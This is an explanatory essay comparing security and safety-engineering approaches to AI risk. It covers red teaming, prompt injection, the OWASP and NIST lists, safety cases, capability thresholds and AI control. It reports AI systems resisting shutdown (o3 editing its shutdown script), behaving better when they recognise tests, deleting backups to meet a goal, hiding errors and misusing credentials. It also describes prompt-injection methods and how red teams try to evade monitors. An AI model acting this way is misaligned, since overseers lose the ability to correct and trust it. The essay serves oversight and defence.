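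The best defence of the practice comes from people who do it for a living. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how it works. The team first considers what harm a product could do where people will actually use it, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. That someone need not be an attacker, as their five case studies show:

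| Product | Whom the team imitated | What the team examined |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Whether instructions placed in an image get past its refusals (they often did) |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Whether it could run a persuasive phone scam by itself |
| Chatbot | User in distress | How it responds to grief or talk of self-harm |
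| Image generator | Ordinary user | Which gender it gives to secretaries and bosses |
| Video-processing service | Hostile user | Whether an outdated component exposes internal systems (it did) |

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, and a safety engineer would agree.

They also report that simple tricks often work as well as the mathematically optimised attacks that researchers favour. More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. In one family of Microsoft models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make it easier for users to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

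The team answers part of Khlaaf's criticism by testing whole products as well as models, and by looking for harm that involves no attacker. But none of the five case studies records whether anyone at Microsoft noticed the attack as it happened, so her point about detection and response still applies. The team finds risks and leaves the repairs to the people who build each product.

Such exercises also don't show how common a failure is. For the image generator, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. If none of the 50 results for a prompt is harmful, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, by the 3/n rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they often can't tell how likely a prompt is to cause harm, or why it does. By contrast, they consider the severity of traditional vulnerabilities straightforward to assess, which seems optimistic given how many CVSS users changed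 their own ratings within nine months.

Microsoft has since automated more of the work. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat as a system changes. This would help the hospital, because its supplier may update the model at any time. The tests can show whether an old failure has returned, but somebody still has to look for new ones.

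### Prompt injection

Most of the security profession's work on language models concerns prompt injection, an attack in which, for example, the hospital agent could follow instructions contained in a patient's reply. The term dates only from 2022.

SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks similar. It is named after SQL, the language of database commands. A booking page might insert whatever a patient types in the "surname" box into one of these commands. If an attacker typed part of a command instead of a surname, the database would carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

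A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, a patient's question and a letter from another clinic as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. It may have learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that it will.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to favour the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, or filtering out suspicious phrases. But David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, will never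 be completely preventable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model may produce any output once it has read untrusted text, and may reveal any private information it has been given. But they expect layers of defence to eventually contain most prompt injection, as they have for buffer overflows, a class of memory error that was a serious problem in the early 2000s. David C would probably object to the comparison, because a processor can keep data and instructions apart in memory and a language model can't. Who is right depends on whether somebody invents a model that enforces this separation.

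### How the profession accepts the remaining risk

The NCSC article advises owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk. They should make attacks less likely, limit what a successful attack can do, and watch for attempts. If the remaining risk is more than they can tolerate, a language model may be the wrong tool. This resembles the top band of HSE's scheme, where no benefit normally justifies the risk, but the NCSC gives no figures and leaves the judgment to the owner.

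Of these measures, limiting the damage deserves most of the money. Suppose a stolen medical record sells for £5. The hospital agent as first planned could expose 200,000 of them, worth £1 million, and an attack costs the £230 assumed earlier. A filter that made the attack ten times as expensive would still leave an enormous profit. If an ordinary program lets the agent see only one patient's file at a time, a successful attack yields £5 and isn't worth £230. (Someone who wants a particular politician's record might still pay.)

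Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the general aim as making an attack take far more resources than the attacker would gain from it. But attacks now take fewer resources. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, cites a November report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group on an AI agent that read security patches, built working exploits from them and breached a server with no human directing it. Defences that rely on attacks taking time and skill are likely to weaken first.

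David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. The chief information security officer's earlier design already applies this to patients' replies, but not to letters from other clinics, which sit in the patient's own file and could contain hidden instructions. After reading such a letter, the agent should be able to do only what the hospital would allow that clinic to do, which might include requesting an appointment but not cancelling an operation.

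The article also suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, perhaps including all of the model's inputs and outputs. A series of failed commands may give early warning of an attack. The hospital would have to weigh the benefit of logging against the privacy risk of keeping the log.

### The OWASP lists

Security teams need to agree on what to look for, and many start with lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers. It released its first list for language models in 2023, and in December 2025 added one for agents. The table shows that list beside the 2025 edition of the one for language models:

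| Rank | Language model applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Hijacking of the agent's goal |
| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | Misuse of tools |
| 3 | Weaknesses in the supply chain | Abuse of identity and privileges |
| 4 | Poisoned data or models | Weaknesses in the agent's supply chain |
| 5 | Careless handling of the model's output | Unexpected execution of code |
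| 6 | Excessive agency | Poisoned memory or context |
| 7 | Leaks of the developer's hidden instructions | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Weaknesses in embeddings | Failures that cascade from agent to agent |
| 9 | Misinformation | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| 10 | Unlimited use of resources | Rogue agents |

The first rows of both lists would have made sense to a security engineer in 2008. Some later rows go beyond attacks. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker, and "excessive agency" means developers have given a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The hospital agent has too much of all three because it can read every note, message every patient and send medical instructions without approval.

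The entry on rogue agents comes closest to alignment research. It covers agents that depart from their intended function, whether or not an attack caused this. In one scenario, an agent told to reduce cloud computing costs finds that deleting the backups works best. Alignment researchers would call this a misspecified objective. The entry is last on the list, but a team that works through the whole list will at least have to discuss it.

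### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

OWASP ranks problems for people who build applications. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, revised in March 2025, gives researchers and standards writers common terms for attacks. It classifies them by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An attacker who poisons training data, for example, acts before the model is finished and may never need access to it later.

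For models that predict or classify, NIST lists three attacker goals, which follow the security profession's triad: making the system unavailable, corrupting its results, and extracting private information. For generative models it adds a fourth, enabling misuse, in which a person gets around a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output. Breaking a restriction therefore counts as an attack even if the model is undamaged and the output is useless, which settles, for NIST, the dispute over jailbreaks that Qi and colleagues described.

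NIST's taxonomy deliberately excludes harm without an attacker. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* notes that NIST does not claim the taxonomy is exhaustive. Cisco rated how well the main lists cover seven areas, including harmful content and multi-agent systems. It judged that OWASP fully covered none of them and that NIST fully covered only one, a system's whole lifecycle. It gave its own framework full marks on all seven. Cisco sells security products, so these ratings are better evidence of gaps in the other lists than of the merits of its own.

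### The renamed institutes

Governments also moved towards the language of security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

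The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and would evaluate "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

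Both institutes had already done security work under their old names. In January 2025 the American one reported tests in which it and British colleagues tried to hijack an AI agent through the text it read. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time and their best new one 81%, so a developer who had tested only against the old attack would have badly overestimated the agent's resistance.

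The changes affected work on alignment differently in the two countries. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so it clearly still considered loss of control part of its job. Such work was harder to reconcile with the American remit, where wording like "demonstrable" put the emphasis on dangers that tests can already show. Both bodies gave discrimination less attention, which left more of that work to privacy offices and equality regulators.

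### Agents as insiders

Until recently, security teams assumed in most of this work that the danger came from outside the system and that the agent was at worst the attacker's tool. In autumn 2026, Microsoft began to describe the agent itself as a possible source of danger.

On 14 September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, summarises its main rules:

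- A model must not assist with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whoever asks.
- It must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people.
- It must keep to the task its operator gave it and not expand its own goals.
- It must not hide its actions, and its reasoning must be visible.
- Any other AI system to which it delegates work must obey limits at least as strict.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model that completes its task by breaking a rule has failed. Reuters interprets this as a response to fears that AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a job (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that discussion of AI safety had become urgent after OpenAI agents hacked the Hugging Face platform in July. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans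 to use a revised version from 2027.

The draft resembles a company's rules for its staff, and it likewise depends on models following it. One provision is that web pages and other outside content must not change a model's core rules. If David C is right, training can make a model more likely to comply but can't guarantee it.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed the case where a model doesn't comply. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that companies should treat advanced models as they treat powerful employees. Even without malice, anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or be compromised. The controls on what a model can reach and do must therefore sit outside it. Nadella traces this to a 1970s security principle, which is essentially Anderson's reference monitor.

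*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven rules in the essay. They include keeping tamper-proof records that people can read, testing the whole system continuously, and telling the people affected when something goes wrong. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. If the person on duty at the hospital takes ten minutes to stop the agent, it will send about 70 more messages in that time.

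Another rule is that no model should verify its own work. If two independent checkers each miss 1 dangerous message in 100, only 1 in 10,000 will get past both. But a second copy of the same model may miss exactly the same messages as the first, which wouldn't help the hospital. Nadella therefore wants companies to use different models, though he warns that a company can still end up with one opaque system monitoring another. He also insists on being able to read a model's reasoning, but admits that the text may not faithfully reflect what the model is doing.

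The comparison with employees has limits. The prospect of dismissal or prison deters many people from abusing their access, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to deter a model. Security teams have also never been very good at stopping insiders, and an agent has legitimate access, just as the rogue administrator in the STRIDE memo did.

### What limiting access can and can't do

Lin and colleagues define a security problem as one with an asset, an adversary who intends harm, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. They treat misaligned objectives as a safety problem. Nadella's definition does not require an adversary who intends harm, which brings security closer to hazard analysis. This matters considerably for some of the five alignment concerns.

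The security approach helps most with loss of control. In Palisade's experiments, o3 could disable the shutdown script because it could edit the script. A security engineer would consider that access a basic mistake and put the off switch on a system the model can't reach. How long that works depends on how good models become at finding flaws in the systems around them. Nadella expects that more advanced models will need more advanced containment.

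Of the three professions, security is also the best prepared for models that behave deceptively during tests, because its members expect opponents to hide things. Nadella's rule that nobody should rely on a model's own account of its actions is sound, but logs only record what an agent has done so far. A model that recognises a red team's exercise may behave well throughout it, and a model can probably recognise a staged attack more easily than office staff can recognise a staged burglary. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to probe for deception among their open questions.

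Misspecified objectives are harder to deal with. Limits on access can prevent the most drastic shortcuts, such as deleting backups to save money, but not harm that the agent does with permissions it needs. The agent that reduces missed appointments by offering unreliable patients only slots they will decline needs permission to offer slots. It doesn't break into any system, and every entry in its log shows an authorised action. Microsoft's rule that a violation counts as failure would help only if somebody had thought to write a rule about how slots are offered.

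The same goes for a misgeneralised goal. Suppose the agent learned during training to end conversations quickly, because short exchanges usually meant the patient was satisfied. It might then reassure a patient with worrying symptoms when it should have passed the message to a nurse. This would look like normal work to the security team. A red team that imitates ordinary patients, as Microsoft's does, might find the problem by chance. A clinician reading the conversations would be more likely to notice it, because recognising it takes medical knowledge.

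The gradual loss of human influence involves no breach, because the people in charge grant every permission themselves. A proposal from Neely could still help track it. Neely points out that ability and authority are separate questions, so a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over a company's treasury account, and a well-run company keeps an audited register of who may decide what. Neely would put every AI agent on that register. A hospital that did so could see how many decisions it had handed over in a year. The security officer could confirm that somebody had authorised each entry, but the board would have to decide when the hospital had handed over too many.

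## How safety engineering entered frontier AI companies, from 2023

Khlaaf's objection to AI companies' red teaming was part of a larger complaint that the companies had misunderstood what safety engineers mean by "safety". In 2022 Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers had adapted the US military's severity categories to language models that write code. They classed discrimination that could lead to mental or physical harm, for instance, as "critical". By March 2023 Khlaaf thought the list of hazard sources in that work was too general to help anyone search for hazards systematically.

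### Why an aligned system can still be unsafe

Khlaaf argues that alignment is just one more *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. Alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values, which is one of the things people want from a system.

Safety engineers ask whom the system could hurt even if it met all its requirements, and they write separate safety requirements to prevent that. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes:

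- **System requirement:** the car gets into the right lane for an approaching turn.
- **Safety requirement:** the car does not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

If a self-driving car doing 20 metres per second moves in front of a car doing 30, the driver behind has to lose 10 metres per second before the gap closes. Braking at the permitted rate of 2 metres per second squared takes five seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 25 metres. The self-driving car must therefore leave at least 25 metres, plus room for the other driver's reaction time. If it pulls out with a gap of only 15 metres, it makes its turn and does what its passenger wanted, but the other driver has to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared.

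Khlaaf concludes that AI developers have "abdicated" safety by treating a system as safe if it does what they intend. Even with good intentions, developers still need a hazard analysis, because a complex system can cause harm that nobody looked for.

The argument ends with the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. A general-purpose model has no such stated conditions, and Khlaaf considers its risks "intractable" to assess because it has too many possible uses. Khlaaf would instead assess each use separately, for each combination of users, routes to harm, protected characteristics and assets. The sample lists' 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics already make 323 combinations. Limiting the assessment to health care reduces these to 19,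 though the assessor must still multiply them by the kinds of user and everything else on the lists.

The hospital could define its messaging agent's domain as English-language conversations with adult outpatients about appointments only. An ordinary program can enforce the limits on patient age and message type. But it can't reliably tell when a reply about parking also mentions chest pain, so the hospital would depend on the language model to detect that it had left its domain.

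Khlaaf leaves the problem of estimating likelihood to future research. Developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so careful development methods provide less evidence about its behaviour than they do for ordinary software.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini were mainly answering other researchers, who had proposed uniting AI ethics and AI safety under safety engineering, but their objection also bears on Khlaaf. They argue that calling AI safety a branch of engineering adds nothing if it means only that both try to prevent harm, and that if it means AI safety research must use engineering methods, it excludes work that aims to prevent harm in other ways.

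The excluded work includes licensing proposals, philosophical work on whose values a model should follow, and attempts to estimate the risk from power-seeking systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary matters because it influences who gets funding and whom governments consult. A hazard analysis of the hospital's agent would not show whether a country should allow anyone to train a much more capable model.

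They also regard studies of misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals as hazard identification, whereas Khlaaf holds that alignment is not even a subset of safety. Both positions have merit. Alignment is not enough for safety, as the lane change shows, and a weak system can be safe without it if other equipment constrains the system. But if a system is capable enough to defeat that equipment, the hazard analysis has to consider whether it would try. A safety engineer then needs evidence from alignment research, whether or not alignment is classed as part of safety.

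### PHASE and other adaptations of STPA

Safety engineers already had a method, STPA, for systems that harm people while working as specified. It searches for unsafe commands. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon tested how much of STPA had to change for AI by applying it to three systems, based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

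They found that the method could reveal hazards that build up from several issues, none of which looks serious alone. Suppose the supplier updates the hospital's model, and its messages become slightly longer. The hospital's text service has always cut off messages after 300 characters. One day it cuts off the last line of a message, which told a patient not to eat after midnight. Testing the model and the text service separately would not reveal the problem, because the model wrote a correct message and the text service worked as designed.

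Under PHASE, analysts also record social causes of harm, trace each harm to people who can act on it, and keep looking for new hazards after launch. Tracing harms this way would have helped the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022, who often found problems they had no authority to fix.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius observed that frontier AI companies published safety frameworks without describing any structured way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary AI agent that worked inside an AI company and might smuggle out sensitive data. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that this agent would be safe. Mylius listed the unsafe commands in this set-up, worked out how some of them could arise, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

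In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Doshi, Hong and colleagues propose turning the results of STPA into rules that a program can enforce on an agent's tool use. For the hospital, such a rule might block any message about a medicine unless the agent has checked the prescribing system within the past minute. This would prevent the outdated nine o'clock reminder.

This shows that STPA can be applied to AI, but not how many hazards it misses or whether its results prevent accidents. To find out, researchers would need to compare systems developed using STPA with similar systems developed without it. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so companies need another way to decide how much risk is too much.

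### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most frontier companies define capabilities that they consider dangerous and base safety decisions on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from three companies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if protective measures were inadequate. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

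On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards rather than abandoning the release. Similarly, the American military standard allows a project to continue with a High risk if the right official accepts it.

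A *risk threshold* instead limits the chance of a given amount of harm. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Their example is a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

Suppose criminals have a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year without the model, and the company allows the model to raise that chance by up to 1 percentage point. One group of forecasters thinks the model would raise it to 4.5%, and another thinks 7%. The decision then depends on which group the company believes. It is much easier to test whether the model can break into 20 well-protected computers in a week.

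But that test measures only part of the risk. A model that can break into all 20 is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only 50 vetted security researchers have access, and more dangerous still if hospitals have not updated their software. Koessler and colleagues therefore considered risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds more practical. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide what risk the public should bear.

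Capability thresholds partly address Khlaaf's complaint about operating domains. A company can't list every use of a general-purpose model, but it can list a few disasters and test whether the model could contribute to them. This leaves all other harms for somebody else to assess.

### OpenAI's framework and the missing probability

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these it describes three tiers of capability, of which two sets are shown here in shortened form:

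| Tier | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources, or assists attacks that use known methods | Completes multi-step tasks, and deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection |
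| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI treats the results of one round of capability tests as a minimum, because better tools or prompts may reveal more capability. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This resembles HSE's advice to assume that a very uncertain event will happen. OpenAI considers most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and its work on manipulation to be at an early stage.

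OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of its four kinds of risk. It will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it records why it considers the risk acceptable. But its rules for accepting risk do not specify what probability of harm is acceptable. Instead, it decides by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

HSE considered an industrial accident of nearly the same size, killing 50 or more people, intolerable if its estimated frequency at one site was above 1 in 5,000 a year. If five AI companies each ran that risk, such a disaster would happen about once in 1,000 years. HSE's figure may be wrong for AI, since people near a chemical plant know where it is, but critics can dispute a specific number.

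No major developer appears to have published an equivalent. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", again without a number. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 did include numbers, such as a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limits a test result, not the chance of a disaster. If attempts were independent, a person who asked 60 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from a model that answered 1 in 20.

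Companies have a reasonable excuse for not stating a target risk. By the 3/n rule, it would take 15,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the frequency was below 1 in 5,000 a year. A company would instead have to combine estimates, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how much a model would help them, and these may be badly wrong. Still, HSE's own figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, not a precise measurement. A company could state a target even if it can't prove that it has met it.

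Former insiders have called for regulation closer to that of other dangerous industries. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's former safety lead said releases of frontier models should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI itself favours common rules, but ties them to capability. The news briefing *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company proposed that developers show their safeguards work before their systems pass agreed levels of ability. At the first level, developers would have to show that people can monitor what the system does. The briefing notes that the proposal leaves open who would verify this.

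OpenAI's definition of severe harm could also miss deaths spread across many hospitals. Under the earlier assumptions, the hospital's agent would kill one patient about every three years. If 1,000 hospitals used the same agent, it would kill more than 300 people a year, but probably nobody would count these scattered deaths as a single incident. A clinical safety officer could therefore not conclude from the supplier's framework that the model was safe for patients.

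### Safety cases for frontier models

While companies wrote thresholds, the UK's AI Safety Institute explored whether they could use safety cases. In November 2024 its researchers and outside colleagues published a template for arguing that a model could not do serious harm through cyberattacks. It breaks the argument into steps that a critic can challenge:

1. List the ways in which someone might use the model to cause such harm, for example by having it write malicious software for a beginner.
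2. For each of these, choose test tasks that are a good substitute for the real thing.
3. Decide how to test the model, including what tools it gets and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.
4. Show that it fails the tasks, and that someone who can't get this help from the model can't do unacceptable harm with it.

Companies were already running tests like these, but they mostly didn't state the argument connecting the results to safety. With the template, a critic can object that the test tasks were harder than a real attack, or that the testers gave the model poor tools.

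*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed more broadly that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, which again raises the question of what is acceptable. The proposal does not cover businesses that build products on somebody else's model, so the hospital would need its own safety case for the agent, even if the supplier had an excellent one for the model.

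After Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous in this way. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had anticipated this problem in a March 2024 paper, which described other arguments that developers might use as models improved, such as that control measures were strong enough or that the model could be trusted despite its abilities. These arguments are harder to support because it is easier to show that a model fails at a task than to show that it wouldn't do a task it is capable of.

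### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Some people who worked on safety cases in Britain moved to frontier AI companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led its safety cases programme.

By August 2026 OpenAI was worried about training its models as well as releasing them. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment.

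On 28 September the company published guidelines on what such evidence should look like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of this kind. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

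*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), a Chinese news report by 卜, says the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it, and how it finds faulty exercises that reward cheating. It also reports that training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm within a set time.

Someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

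The dissenting report is a sensible response to Leveson's criticism that people arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The automatic stop is also good safety engineering, since a tired or distracted employee can't keep a dangerous run going by doing nothing. A similar stop might have helped at Tempe, where the car kept driving while the safety driver watched a phone.

A training run also suits a safety case better than a general release does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". During training, the company knows which computers the model runs on, which tools it has and which staff are on duty. These known conditions are close to an operating domain, which the company loses when millions of people start using the model.

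The main weakness is that the reviewers work for the company that wants to finish the run. The guidelines give an internal oversight committee and auditors access to the safety case, whereas a North Sea operator has to submit its case to a regulator. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extended the approach by requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This is an improvement, but the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

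In the second half of 2026 OpenAI also dismissed Wang and two colleagues who worked on alignment, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The reasons are in dispute. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to the press and argue that the dismissals have made staff afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. If they are right about the effect on staff, it would also damage the safety cases, because a dissenting report is worth little if its writer fears being fired.

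### Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a criticism of the companies' frameworks, comparing them with the engineering of critical systems such as flight control. They thought the frameworks defined the system too narrowly, as the model without the equipment, people and organisations that use it. They also found that companies had not said enough about which risks were tolerable, and OpenAI's 2026 framework does not fully address this.

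Their deepest objection is that AI developers lack a theory for predicting a model's behaviour from the evidence they have, and that putting test results into a well-organised safety case does not supply one. An engineer who tests a bridge with a 40-tonne lorry can use mechanics to predict how it will respond to a 30-tonne lorry. Nobody has an equally good theory for predicting how a language model will respond to a new question from its answers to 10,000 others.

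Bloomfield and Rushby also stress that critical systems need confidence several orders of magnitude greater than everyday systems do, and that just repeating everyday methods can't provide it. For example, demonstrating that a system meets the usual aviation target would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

AI companies should probably call their safety cases something more modest until they are more rigorous. The name could mislead a hospital or a minister who remembers only that the company has a safety case, and the Nimrod's crew died in an aircraft that had one. A rough safety case may still be better than none. The UK institute's template already makes assumptions easier to find, and OpenAI admits that its own guidelines fall short of aviation's standards.

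### The safety engineering framing and the five alignment concerns

Safety engineers are well prepared for misspecified objectives because they don't need an attacker or a broken part to recognise a hazard. One example is the agent that reduces missed appointments by offering unreliable patients only slots they will decline. An analyst using STPA would list "offers a slot" as a command and ask when it would be unsafe. One answer is when the patient can't accept the slot and needs treatment soon. The analyst would then look for feedback that alerts the hospital when such patients have stopped coming, and find none.

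An operating domain gives some protection against misgeneralised goals, because it keeps a system in conditions like those of its tests. It would have prevented the failure of Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting AI only if someone had specified that the coin must be at the end of the level. Normally nobody would specify this, because they would not know that it mattered. The hospital could likewise specify the patients, languages and topics its agent may handle and still not discover that the agent had learned to end conversations quickly.

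Deceptive behaviour under test causes more trouble, because safety engineers infer how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Suppose the hospital needs 30,000 test messages without a dangerous error to put the rate below 1 in 10,000. It gets that result, but the model recognised 27,000 of the messages as tests and was more careful with those. Only the other 3,000 show how it ordinarily behaves, so the rate could be nearly 1 in 1,000, or ten dangerous messages a day. If the model recognised all of them, the hospital has learned nothing about ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The hospital doesn't know how many the model recognised.

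There is good evidence that models' ability to recognise tests is a practical problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that training had greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in two models, but that part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested. 卜 reports that OpenAI's 2026 guidelines tell developers to track such recognition during training. One of the main ways to notice it is to monitor a model's written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues mention a drop in how well people could do this for Astra-class models. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a valve, although none of this shows that models usually hide dangerous intentions.

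The hospital's two employees avoid much of the difficulty by reading real messages each morning, because the agent can't tell in advance which ones they will choose. If they read a random sample before the messages went out, they could also prevent some of the harm. A hundred messages a day is a small sample, but each is more informative than a staged test that the model may recognise.

AI companies can also stop relying on the model's good behaviour. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), which Korbak co-wrote, sets out an argument for doing this, which Mylius later analysed. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to smuggle out data, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The argument does not depend on the real agent being honest during tests, but it assumes that the red team is at least as good at evading the safeguards as the real agent would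 be, and that the safeguards work as well in use as in the exercise. Both assumptions become harder to defend as models improve.

To guard against loss of control, safety engineers would treat the off switch as a protective function and give it a target, such as failing at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. They can calculate whether a pressure valve meets such a target because the gas can't reprogram the valve. The calculation is invalid for a model that can interfere with its own off switch, as o3 did. The engineers would first have to prevent that interference, and would need help from security staff.

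The companies are at least beginning to collect the kind of accident reports that other industries depend on. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation. Six incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. They are still useful for hazard analysis, because analysts can now work from real examples of such behaviour instead of imagining it.

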